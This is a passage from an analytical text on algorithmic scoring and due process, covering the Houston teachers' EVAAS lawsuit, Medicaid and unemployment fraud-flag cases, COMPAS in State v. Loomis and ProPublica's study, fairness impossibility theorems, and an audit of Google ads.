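In 2012 the district added a new reason for not renewing a teacher's contract: "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data". It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, with −2.00 on the value-added measure as the cutoff. It judged principals partly on whether the district met this goal. The district fell well short, as only 20 to 25 percent of the teachers rated ineffective left in the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

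The district said it never dismissed anyone solely because of a low score, but Smith thought the records indicated otherwise. The union's president had identified twelve members whose contracts the district had sought to end because of their scores, and the district had approved severance packages for dozens of other teachers it had proposed to let go for poor performance and a lack of student progress. But all twelve had resigned, retired or moved to other posts without termination proceedings, so their cases could not show how a hearing officer would have treated a teacher who disputed her score.

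This gap did not defeat the claim, because the teachers wanted an injunction, not damages. They needed to show only a realistic threat to a constitutionally protected interest, and most of them had a property interest in their jobs at least until their current contracts ran out.

### Why the due process claim survived

Texas law already allowed a teacher facing termination to bring a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses, present her own evidence and address the school board. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, also requires a public school employer to explain the reason for a dismissal in enough detail for the employee to show any error in it. Houston's teachers said they could not show errors in a value-added score.

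The district conceded most of the facts. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and refused to show them even to the district. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to audit them, and it accepted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher but could not reproduce the scores either.

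Smith defined the accuracy at issue narrowly. A score was accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method, from the right data and with working software, whether or not the score measured good teaching.

Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate just one score, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. For example, a model might compare each of ten teachers with the group's average. If nine have students who grew by 10 points, and a typing error records the tenth teacher's students as growing by 5, the average is 9.5 and the nine teachers score +0.5. Correcting the error raises the average to 10, and all ten score zero. With thousands of teachers the shift would usually be tiny, but Houston reported scores to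 two decimal places, and a hundredth could move a teacher into another band. Because of this "house-of-cards fragility", as Smith called it, a teacher needed the data behind every score to verify her own.

The main precedent was a 1982 Fifth Circuit case about drug tests, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*. Laboratory tests had found traces of cocaine in the urine of two air traffic controllers, who lost their jobs. By the time they challenged the results, the samples no longer existed. The Fifth Circuit overturned the dismissals because the controllers could not test the samples themselves, even though they knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to cross-examine its director. The tests were the only meaningful evidence against them, so disputing the results was probably their only way to win.

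Smith found the teachers in the same position as the controllers. Houston had given them an overview of EVAAS and lists of the students linked to them, much as the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods. He thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is routine and widely accepted, while value-added scoring was a recent method that academics still disputed.

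The analogy is imperfect because the controllers' samples were gone, while the data and code behind the teachers' scores still existed and belonged partly to another company. The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the district could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If a public agency bases high-stakes decisions on an algorithm too secret to allow due process, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

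Scholars of secret scoring had mostly debated how much a firm should disclose, and to whom. Smith's remedy avoids that argument by restricting the government's use of the score. It protects the teachers well, but the public would learn nothing more about how EVAAS works, and SAS could keep selling it for other uses.

### The claims that failed

The teachers lost on their other claims. They argued first that EVAAS was irrational and so violated "substantive" due process, which limits what a government may do even when its procedures are fair. They said the scores were volatile, depended on the choice of test and were biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. But the legal standard is very lenient, and one of their own experts had agreed that there was "pretty good evidence" that EVAAS scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results.

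Three courts elsewhere had already rejected similar challenges. In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), a Tennessee federal court gave examples of measures that really would be irrational, such as rating the state's teachers by test scores in Arizona or by whether Nashville's baseball team had a winning season. In *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), another Tennessee court reasoned that a 68 percent confidence level must be acceptable, since a civil trial can be decided on 51 percent. The comparison is loose because the civil standard concerns whether a particular claim is more likely true than not, while a confidence level describes how a method performs over many uses. At the 68 percent level, chance alone would put about a third of exactly average teachers outside the middle band. Smith did not rely on the comparison, but he accepted the broader view that the Constitution lets governments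 use "blunt tools".

The vagueness claim failed because the teachers knew that they could lose their jobs over a low score and knew in general terms what the score measured. Smith held that a clear rule is not vague just because it is unfair or prone to error.

In their equal protection claim, the teachers alleged that supervisors had to bring the rest of the appraisal, their ratings of classroom practice, into line with the EVAAS scores. The district denied this. Smith found a genuine dispute about the facts but did not see how such a practice classified people in the way that equal protection law addresses. If the allegation was true, classroom observation was no longer an independent check on the accuracy of the score.

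Under Smith's reasoning, a government may judge its employees by a crude measure if it calculates their scores correctly, but it may not dismiss them over scores they cannot check.

### A settlement instead of a trial

Before any trial, the district asked for summary judgment, which a court grants when the evidence leaves no important dispute for a trial to settle. On 4 May 2017 Smith denied the request on the procedural due process claim and granted it on the others. He decided that the teachers could win the procedural claim at trial on the evidence, but he did not enter a final judgment that the district had violated their rights.

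That trial never took place because the district settled in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as grounds for termination. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the union's national parent, this promise applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score, and the district would also set up a panel of staff and officials to advise on appraisal. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

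The settlement bound only Houston, and it left the district free to use value-added scores again if it found a vendor that let teachers check them. The union's local president said no contractor was willing or able to do that. Because nobody appealed, the Fifth Circuit did not rule on whether *Banks* covers algorithms, and a district court's opinion does not bind other judges. Smith noted that Wisconsin's highest court had held in *State v. Loomis* that a sentencing judge's use of a secret risk score did not violate due process.

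### Crawford and Schultz's data due process

Houston's teachers had notice and a right to a hearing, but they could not contest the evidence that mattered most. In *Big Data and Due Process* (2014), Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, had proposed a set of procedures that included access to such evidence. They meant the procedures to apply mainly to private companies.

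Crawford and Schultz began with the retailer Target, which had predicted from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant and sent them advertising to match. Rules about consent to data collection did not help, because Target had inferred the pregnancies instead of asking about them. They called this a "predictive privacy harm" and proposed "procedural data due process" as the remedy. An earlier working paper, Crawford and Schultz (2013), set out the parts of that remedy. Anyone using big data to judge people would have to disclose what they were predicting and from what sources. The people judged could examine the data and the logic, and correct errors. A neutral "data arbiter", possibly the Federal Trade Commission, would investigate complaints of bias using an audit trail.

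Where a company claimed secrecy, the arbiter could examine the system on people's behalf. That might not have satisfied *Banks*, which gave the controllers a right to test the evidence themselves. But nobody outside SAS was checking Houston's scores, and a serious independent audit would have lowered the risk of error, a factor courts weigh under the *Mathews* test. The settlement left open whether a court would accept such an audit in place of the teacher's own check.

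Crawford and Schultz also valued due process as a separation of powers, in which those who write the rules do not judge individual cases. In Houston, SAS wrote the formula and applied it to each teacher, and a hearing officer could review neither. The teachers at least knew they had scores, but Crawford and Schultz acknowledged that individual hearings are little use to people who never learn that they missed something because of a prediction, such as an advertisement for a house or a job. For those cases they preferred audits by public agencies.

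### O'Neil and the Washington teachers

The best-known account of teacher scoring outside the law schools was O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), which opens with a case from Washington, D.C. Sarah Wysocki taught fifth grade and had excellent reviews from her principal and parents. In 2011 a low value-added score, which made up half of her evaluation, outweighed those reviews, and the district dismissed her along with 205 other teachers.

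Wysocki suspected that the data were wrong. Many of her students had arrived with high test scores from the year before but struggled to read simple sentences. Newspaper investigations later found unusually many erasures on the tests at 41 of the city's schools, including one that had sent students to her. The erasures suggested that staff might have corrected the answers. If so, her students would have appeared to decline when they reached her class. A district official conceded that the erasures were "suggestive" but said that Wysocki had been treated fairly.

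O'Neil's larger criticism was that such a model gets no feedback, because the district fires the teachers the model labels as failures and never finds out whether the label was right. She also called the model a black box and a "fiercely guarded corporate secret".

A researcher at Mathematica, the consultancy that developed the Washington model, disputed most of this. He wrote that value-added scores had never been the only measure, that the district had cut their weight from 50 to 35 percent, and that only about 20 percent of teachers received one. Outside experts also observed lessons, so a model whose scores regularly differed from their ratings would have stood out. Five technical reports on the model were public, along with program code very similar to the model's.

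The reply is convincing on secrecy, at least for the period after the reports appeared. In O'Neil's own account, a teacher asked for details for months before an official told her to wait for a forthcoming report. The reply is weaker on Wysocki, who lost her job because of her score even though other measures favoured her.

Her case also shows a limit of the right the Houston teachers were claiming. Even with the code and all the data, she would have got the same bad score when she repeated the calculation, because it would still have used the suspect test results. She needed evidence about what had happened at another school.

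The book also describes Tim Clifford, a teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a case the podcast Data Skeptic discussed in its review. Both scores may have been calculated correctly. O'Neil blamed small numbers, since a class of 25 or 30 students is far too few to judge a teacher by. Houston partly addressed this problem by dividing estimates by their standard errors, which pulled uncertain ones towards the middle band, but this could not correct for tampered tests.

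### Later rulings on benefits and fraud flags

The later cases against state agencies mostly involved simpler software. Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It searched claimants' records for discrepancies and sent anyone it flagged a multiple-choice questionnaire. A summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) reports that the questionnaires did not tell claimants why they were suspected and that no person took part in the finding of fraud. Failing to return the form or giving certain answers was enough for a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

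One rule treated claimants as fraudulent if they reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned some. It would have flagged a woman who worked through January, lost her job and truthfully reported no earnings in February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS then started collection, which included intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that some of those wrongly accused also lost their homes to foreclosure.

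Anyone could have followed that rule on paper, unlike EVAAS. But claimants could not contest it because the agency did not tell them which rule they had triggered. The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In 2017 it settled a federal suit by committing to the changes, which it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

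Claimants who tried to hold officials personally liable had less success. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let their due process claims proceed, although the officials claimed qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Four years later a divided panel sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury, as Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*. The Houston teachers had avoided the immunity defence by asking only for an injunction.

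Medicaid enrollees in Tennessee won a firmer victory because their case went to trial. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that the state had violated the Medicaid Act, disability law and due process. (This Smith ran the state's Medicaid programme and is not the Houston judge.) Deloitte and other contractors had built the eligibility software for more than $400 million, according to Gizmodo. Because of programming errors and design defects, the software did not consistently check every category under which a person might qualify, although the state said in its notices that it had considered them all. In some notices, the state cited a 95-page compendium of regulations to support a termination.

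The state also refused hearings to people who could not show a "valid factual dispute". But an enrollee has no fact to dispute if the software applied a wrong rule to correct details, as in Citron's Colorado cases. The court held that the policy denied people hearings they were entitled to. The enrollees did not win on every issue. For instance, they failed to prove that the state lacked any system for accommodating disabled people.

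Florida's case, *Chianne D. v. Harris*, was about letters rather than software. On 6 January 2026, Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled that the state's notices ending Medicaid coverage for excess income violated due process, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate* (2026). The class had 497,918 members in March 2024, according to the *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026), a summary by Florida Health Justice Project, one of the organisations that brought the case. The state had argued that the public is presumed to know the law and that anyone could telephone for details, but its call centre blocked 54 percent of calls.

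Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026), who write for another of the organisations behind the suit, list in *Case Explainer* what the order requires a notice to contain: the household size, the income counted, the eligibility category, any change of category, and the income limit. A family can use these to work out the decision for itself. One mother at the trial had a one-year-old who lost coverage, apparently because the state had not counted everyone in the household. A notice stating the household size would have let her see the mistake. Another mother needed more than these figures, because she did not know that she and her newborn were entitled to coverage whatever she earned.

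A teacher could not recalculate an EVAAS score from any list of five facts. Better notices can therefore help people check rules like Florida's, but to check a statistical model, they need access to its data and code. Otherwise, the agency must be willing to do without the model.

Florida appealed in February 2026 and asked for a pause, citing the "extraordinary costs" of writing case-specific notices to more than a million people (Minsky, 2026, *Florida Cites Costs In Seeking Pause On Medicaid Injunction*). Howard had already rejected the argument that complying with the Constitution was too expensive. The National Health Law Program's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* reports that the Eleventh Circuit refused to suspend her order during the appeal, and that Florida had until 1 May to send corrected notices to people without coverage or reinstate their coverage.

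## COMPAS risk scores in court and in the press

About ten months before the Houston decision, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of a secret score in a prison sentencing. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had consulted COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, although its maker would not disclose how it calculated the estimate. While the court was considering his appeal, reporters who also lacked the formula published a study of thousands of COMPAS scores from Florida and concluded that the program was biased against black defendants. The dispute that followed depended on arithmetic that applies to every risk score, whether or not its formula is public.

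### What COMPAS takes in and puts out

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe (now equivant) designed it to help corrections departments decide where to place offenders, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as the state's standard tool in 2012. Judges saw the results attached to the background reports that courts order before sentencing.

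The news organisation ProPublica counted 137 COMPAS questions, which defendants answer in an interview or staff fill in from criminal records. The company equivant said in its 2018 reply to critics, *Official Response to Science Advances*, that most of these questions concern a person's needs and are not used to predict risk.

A COMPAS report assesses a defendant's needs, such as housing, employment and drug treatment. It also includes a bar chart of risk scores for misconduct before trial, recidivism (committing another crime) and violent recidivism. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labelled 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The scores are deciles that rank the defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of a new crime.

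According to Northpointe's user guide, the risk scores depended largely on criminal history and partly on facts that can change, such as drug use and criminal associates. The company treated the weights as a trade secret. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections told its staff that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and had a record of failing under supervision would score medium or high for violence, even if he had never committed a violent offence.

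### Loomis's three arguments

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS scores were high on all three risk measures. The accompanying report cautioned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk scores. The sentences added up to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

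Loomis argued that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways: he could not check the accuracy of information used to sentence him, the judge had sentenced him on group data instead of as an individual, and COMPAS took account of his sex. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) rejected all three arguments in the court's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, and no justice dissented.

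To support his accuracy argument, Loomis relied on cases that gave defendants a right to see the reports judges use. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence had not fully seen. Bradley replied that Loomis had received the same copy of the COMPAS report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 arrests, so he could correct any wrong answers. He could also point to other evidence that the scores were mistaken.

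This answer covers the inputs but not the calculation. The invented lender's loan applicant could confirm that she had missed two payments and still not discover that someone had typed the weight for missed payments as 1.9 instead of 0.9, which would raise her estimated chance of default from 38 to 82 percent. Horne had the same copy, so he could not have spotted such a mistake either. Houston's teachers later won the right to a trial on this point.

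Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the test for scientific evidence at a trial. The court did not consider this argument, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The studies the court reviewed had mixed results. A New York study found that COMPAS was satisfactorily accurate. A 2007 report for California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted recidivism among the state's inmates. A 2010 California study found that the general score met the usual standard but the violence score did not. Wisconsin had not completed a study.

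Bradley partly accepted the argument about group data. She wrote that a COMPAS score would raise a due process problem if it determined a sentence, but that as one factor among several it gave the judge more complete information. Loomis's argument would also count against judges' own predictions. A judge who expects someone with four new arrests on probation to get a fifth relies on how similar people have behaved, without any record of how often such hunches turn out right.

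The secrecy was clearest in the argument about sex, where the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used it. Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor. The state said that men and women took the same assessment and that the program then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of sex without knowing which account was right. Bradley held that either use made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his sex. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, under which accurate statistics are a weaker defence. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law that set different ages for men and women to buy weak beer, despite the state's supporting statistics.

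His case was also poorly suited to testing the issue. Horne said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had not mentioned the scores.

### Five warnings

The court did bar judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision, and a judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the scores. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it.

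Every presentence report with COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately class minority offenders as high risk.
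- The program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the ruling failed to protect defendants' due process rights. The warnings do not help a defendant test his score. A judge who reads that the scores may be unfair to minorities does not learn how large the effect is, or whether to lower a black defendant's 8 to a 7 or a 5. Citron's worry about automation bias also applies, since judges can easily stop noticing a warning printed on every report.

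Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record when they considered it. That would improve the reasons judges give, but a trial judge with a bar chart and a list of warnings has even less information about the tool than the supreme court had.

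A validation study would have helped more. Researchers can do one without the formula, using only the scores and a record of who reoffended. Florida's strong open-records laws let a newsroom do such a study for one county.

### ProPublica's study of Broward County

Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner published "Machine Bias" on 23 May 2016, seven weeks before the Wisconsin ruling. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They then used names and dates of birth to match these people to court records up to April 2016.

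ProPublica's reporters counted a person as having reoffended if the person was arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. This definition followed Northpointe's description of what the score predicted. The reporters grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk". Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

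| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| People with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. The gap was relatively larger for high scores alone, which 16 percent of the black defendants in this group had, compared with 5 percent of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. The scores were not very accurate for anyone. They classified 65 percent of people correctly, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55 percent. Only a fifth of those with a medium or high score for violence were later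 arrested for a violent crime.

ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases in its data and found that about 4 percent had the wrong criminal record attached. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later identified an important error in the two-year files, which many researchers had used. The reporters had removed people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept some who had reoffended. The files therefore contain too many reoffenders, and the figures in the top and bottom rows of the table are too high. The error affects the two middle rows much less, because each covers only reoffenders or only non-reoffenders.

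Northpointe disputed the study's methods and its conclusion. It objected that one of the accuracy tests included people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that this test used a technique that takes time into account. Northpointe's main argument was based on the bottom row of the table, which shows that a medium or high score was followed by a new arrest about equally often for both races. The company argued that the score therefore meant the same thing for black and white defendants. If it did not, a judge would have a reason to treat black and white defendants with the same score differently.

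Northpointe measured what share of the people with high scores reoffended, which is what a judge looking at a score wants to know. ProPublica instead measured what share of the people who did not reoffend had high scores, which matters more to a defendant who is going to stay out of trouble.

### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot satisfy both sides. Her argument uses four quantities, each calculated separately for a group:

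- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with high scores who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who have low scores.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who have high scores.

Any three of these determine the fourth:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

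For example, suppose a group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 50 percent, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35. Of the 500 who will reoffend, 65 percent, or 325, have high scores. They make up 60 percent of all high scorers, so the other 40 percent are about 217 people who will not reoffend. That is 43 percent of the 500 non-reoffenders.

In a second group with a lower base rate of 40 percent and the same PPV and FNR, 260 of the 400 reoffenders get high scores. So do about 173 non-reoffenders, who are only 29 percent of the 600 people who will not reoffend. A high score is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but non-reoffenders in the first group are about one and a half times as likely to get a high score as those in the second.

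In Broward County the gap was wider because the false negative rates also differed. White defendants' scores were lower overall, so a smaller share of them scored above any single cut-off, whether or not they later reoffended.

Chouldechova calculated what would happen if the false positive rate for black defendants were lowered to the white level and high scores had to be equally reliable for both races. Around 70 percent of black reoffenders would receive low scores, compared with 28 percent in the actual data. The alternative is to let a high score mean something different for each race, for example by setting separate cut-offs. This would reduce accuracy less, and Chouldechova thought it might be preferable in some cases. But a court would then treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

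The harm depends on what officials do with a high score. If they jailed every defendant with a medium or high score for 12 months and released the rest, black defendants in Broward who would not have reoffended would serve 5.4 months on average, and their white counterparts 2.8 months. If those scores led to a place in a job programme instead, the black defendants would benefit more.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, which means, for example, that 30 percent of the people in each group with a score of 30 percent reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too. All three can hold only if the scores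 predict perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

The conditions conflict because calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate. Suppose reoffenders average 0.6 in both groups. If half of one group reoffends, its non-reoffenders must average 0.4 to bring the group's average to 0.5. If 40 percent of the other group reoffends, its non-reoffenders must average about 0.27, so the non-reoffenders' averages differ between the groups. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even meeting the conditions approximately is possible only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

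Given these results, the unequal false positive rates reported in "Machine Bias" do not show that a programmer was prejudiced or that the formula was faulty. A carefully built score would have them too, as would a judge whose estimates were calibrated. But the results do not show that COMPAS was fair. The mathematics requires some imbalance but not a particular amount, and it takes the base rates as given.

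The base rates are the weakest part of Northpointe's defence because they count arrests rather than crimes, and most crimes do not lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cited FBI figures for 2015 in which police had solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. If 60 percent of people in each of two groups commit another crime, but police catch five-sixths of the offenders in one group and two-thirds in the other, the recorded rates will be 50 and 40 percent, the same as in the example above. A given score could then correspond to the same rearrest rate in both groups while the scores overstated the difference in their behaviour, and nobody could detect this from the Broward data.

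### How bias enters through the data

Barocas and Selbst (2014) had examined such problems in hiring in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They argued that software can discriminate even if nobody intends it to, because it learns from records of a society that already discriminates. They summarised how this happens for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in July 2015, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015). The article, which first circulated in August 2014 and appeared in the *California Law Review* in 2016, became one of the standard works on the subject.

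An employer that wants software to find good employees first has to define "good" as something measurable, such as sales or years in the job. Different definitions can favour different groups. The software then learns from past employees with labels such as "good" or "poor". If managers gave women lower ratings than men for the same work, the software will learn to predict worse performance from women. In COMPAS the label is a new arrest, and more police in a neighbourhood will lead to more arrests there.

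The sample used to build the software can also cause errors. A firm that has hired few older workers has few examples of older workers who did well, so the software may miss the qualities that made them good at the job. The Wisconsin court raised a similar concern when it noted that COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample.

The choice of features can make the software less accurate for some groups. Many employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university. Reputation is a weak indicator of skill, and relying on it leads employers to overlook capable people from groups who attend prestigious universities less often. More detailed information would help employers identify these people, but an employer may not find it worth paying for.

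A proxy, a feature that stands in for race or another protected trait, can cause harm even when it predicts accurately. The software company Evolv found that employees who lived far from work tended to leave sooner. Distance from a workplace can be closely related to race because American cities are racially segregated. Evolv decided not to use it, but other companies did. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must be related to race before it becomes unacceptable, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

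American employment law handles the last problem particularly badly. Under Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, a worker can challenge a practice that has a disparate impact without proving intent. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to use. Data mining is meant to find features that predict performance, and courts generally accept selection tests that predict it, so an accurate proxy tends to pass.

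Biased labels make inaccurate software hard to challenge in practice, though in theory its inaccuracy should make a challenge easier. A validation study compares the software's predictions with the same biased labels and finds that it works well. If managers underrated women and the software correctly predicts nine in ten of those ratings, the study would find it 90 percent accurate. A worker would also struggle to name a better alternative without knowing what had gone wrong, and an employer that bought the software from a vendor could say it had no means of fixing the problem.

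Barocas and Selbst thought data could reduce discrimination by replacing managers' hunches, and they did not conclude that employers should stop using it. They urged the Commission to acquire the expertise to guide employers. They also pointed out that an employer can change the conditions that make people succeed or fail, for example with better training, instead of only predicting who will fail. The same applies to COMPAS, whose needs assessment was meant to help departments choose treatment that would make a new crime less likely.

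Title VII does not cover criminal sentencing, so a defendant who thought COMPAS was unfair to his race would have to turn to the equal protection clause. The Supreme Court has held since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that disparate impact alone does not violate that clause. Unintended bias of the kind Barocas and Selbst described therefore has even less of a legal remedy in sentencing than in employment.

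### What the formula would have settled

Publishing the COMPAS formula would have answered several questions that people argued about for years. Loomis could have recalculated his own scores, and the Wisconsin court would have known how the program used sex. Publication would also have shown how much weight the formula gave to education and employment, which are plausible proxies for race. Just before "Machine Bias" appeared, Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included such factors, but it withheld the specific calculations.

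The formula would also have helped to settle whether COMPAS scores depended on race, which statistics alone left open. Race was not among the program's questions, but ProPublica calculated that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score even if they had the same sex, number of earlier crimes, broad age group and later record. The reporters sorted ages into three bands, with everyone under 25 in one of them. If COMPAS gave many more points to an 18-year-old than to a 24-year-old, and the black defendants in that band were younger on average, an effect of age would look like an effect of race. Researchers who later tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS without its code had to estimate the effect of age. It did not seem to be linear, although the company had described it that way, and once they subtracted their estimate, the scores no longer necessarily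 depended on race.

On the other hand, the reporters measured the error rates without the formula, and publishing the formula would not have changed those rates. It also would not have shown whether arrests were a fair measure of crime, or whether equal error rates matter more than scores that mean the same for everyone. Those who wanted to test COMPAS in Wisconsin mainly needed data on what had happened to the people scored there.

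Much simpler formulas seem to predict about as well as COMPAS, which is the strongest reason to doubt that its secrecy was justified. In a footnote to her opinion in *Loomis*, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model with four variables (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS. An article in *Science Advances* in January 2018 reported a similar result on the Broward data for a model that used only age and the number of earlier convictions.

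COMPAS's maker, equivant, objected that the 2018 article had wrongly described the tool as using 137 inputs to predict risk, and that the researchers had not tested their own model on an independent sample. The first complaint may be correct, but the number of inputs makes no difference to how often the scores were right, and secrecy made the mistake easy to make. The second complaint is stronger. A rule fitted to Broward County's records has an advantage there over a tool built on a national sample, and it might do worse elsewhere. But a state could fit a simple rule to its own records, which would also provide the local validation that Wisconsin lacked.

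A simple rule would face the same conflict over error rates, because the theorems apply to any method of prediction. It would also rely heavily on earlier arrests, which depend on where police patrol. But a court that switched to such a rule might lose little accuracy, and defendants could calculate their own scores by hand. With the four-variable model, Loomis could have seen how many points he received for being a man and argued about whether a judge should count them.

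## Testing Google's ads from the outside

ProPublica could test COMPAS without its formula because Florida's public records contained both the scores and the later arrests. Google released nothing comparable about its advertisements, so researchers who suspected that the ads treated people differently had to produce their own data through algorithm audits. They posed as users, changed one detail at a time and recorded which ads appeared.

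### Names and arrest records

In 2012 a Google search for Latanya Sweeney, a professor at Harvard, brought up an ad implying that she might have been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records, and its database held no arrest record for her. When the search was for one of several women named Jill or Kristen, the company's ads were neutral or did not appear, although its database listed arrests under most of their names.

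Sweeney (2013) tested whether this was a pattern in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*. She took 61 first names that earlier researchers had identified as mostly black or mostly white, and added Latanya and Latisha from her own observations. Some of the 61 came from an experiment in which employers received near-identical CVs and called back applicants with white names 50 percent more often. She then collected the full names of 2,184 real people with these first names from the web. The photographs she could find matched the expected race for 88 percent of the black-identifying names and 96 percent of the white-identifying ones. Over a month in autumn 2012, she searched for each full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried ads supplied by Google.

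| Instant Checkmate ads suggesting an arrest | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) |
| Google.com | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) |

A gap as large as the one on Reuters.com would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Sweeney also applied US regulators' rule of thumb for hiring, under which a practice is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80 percent of another's. On Reuters.com, 40 percent of the ads for black-identifying names were neutral, compared with 52 percent for white-identifying names, a ratio of 77 percent.

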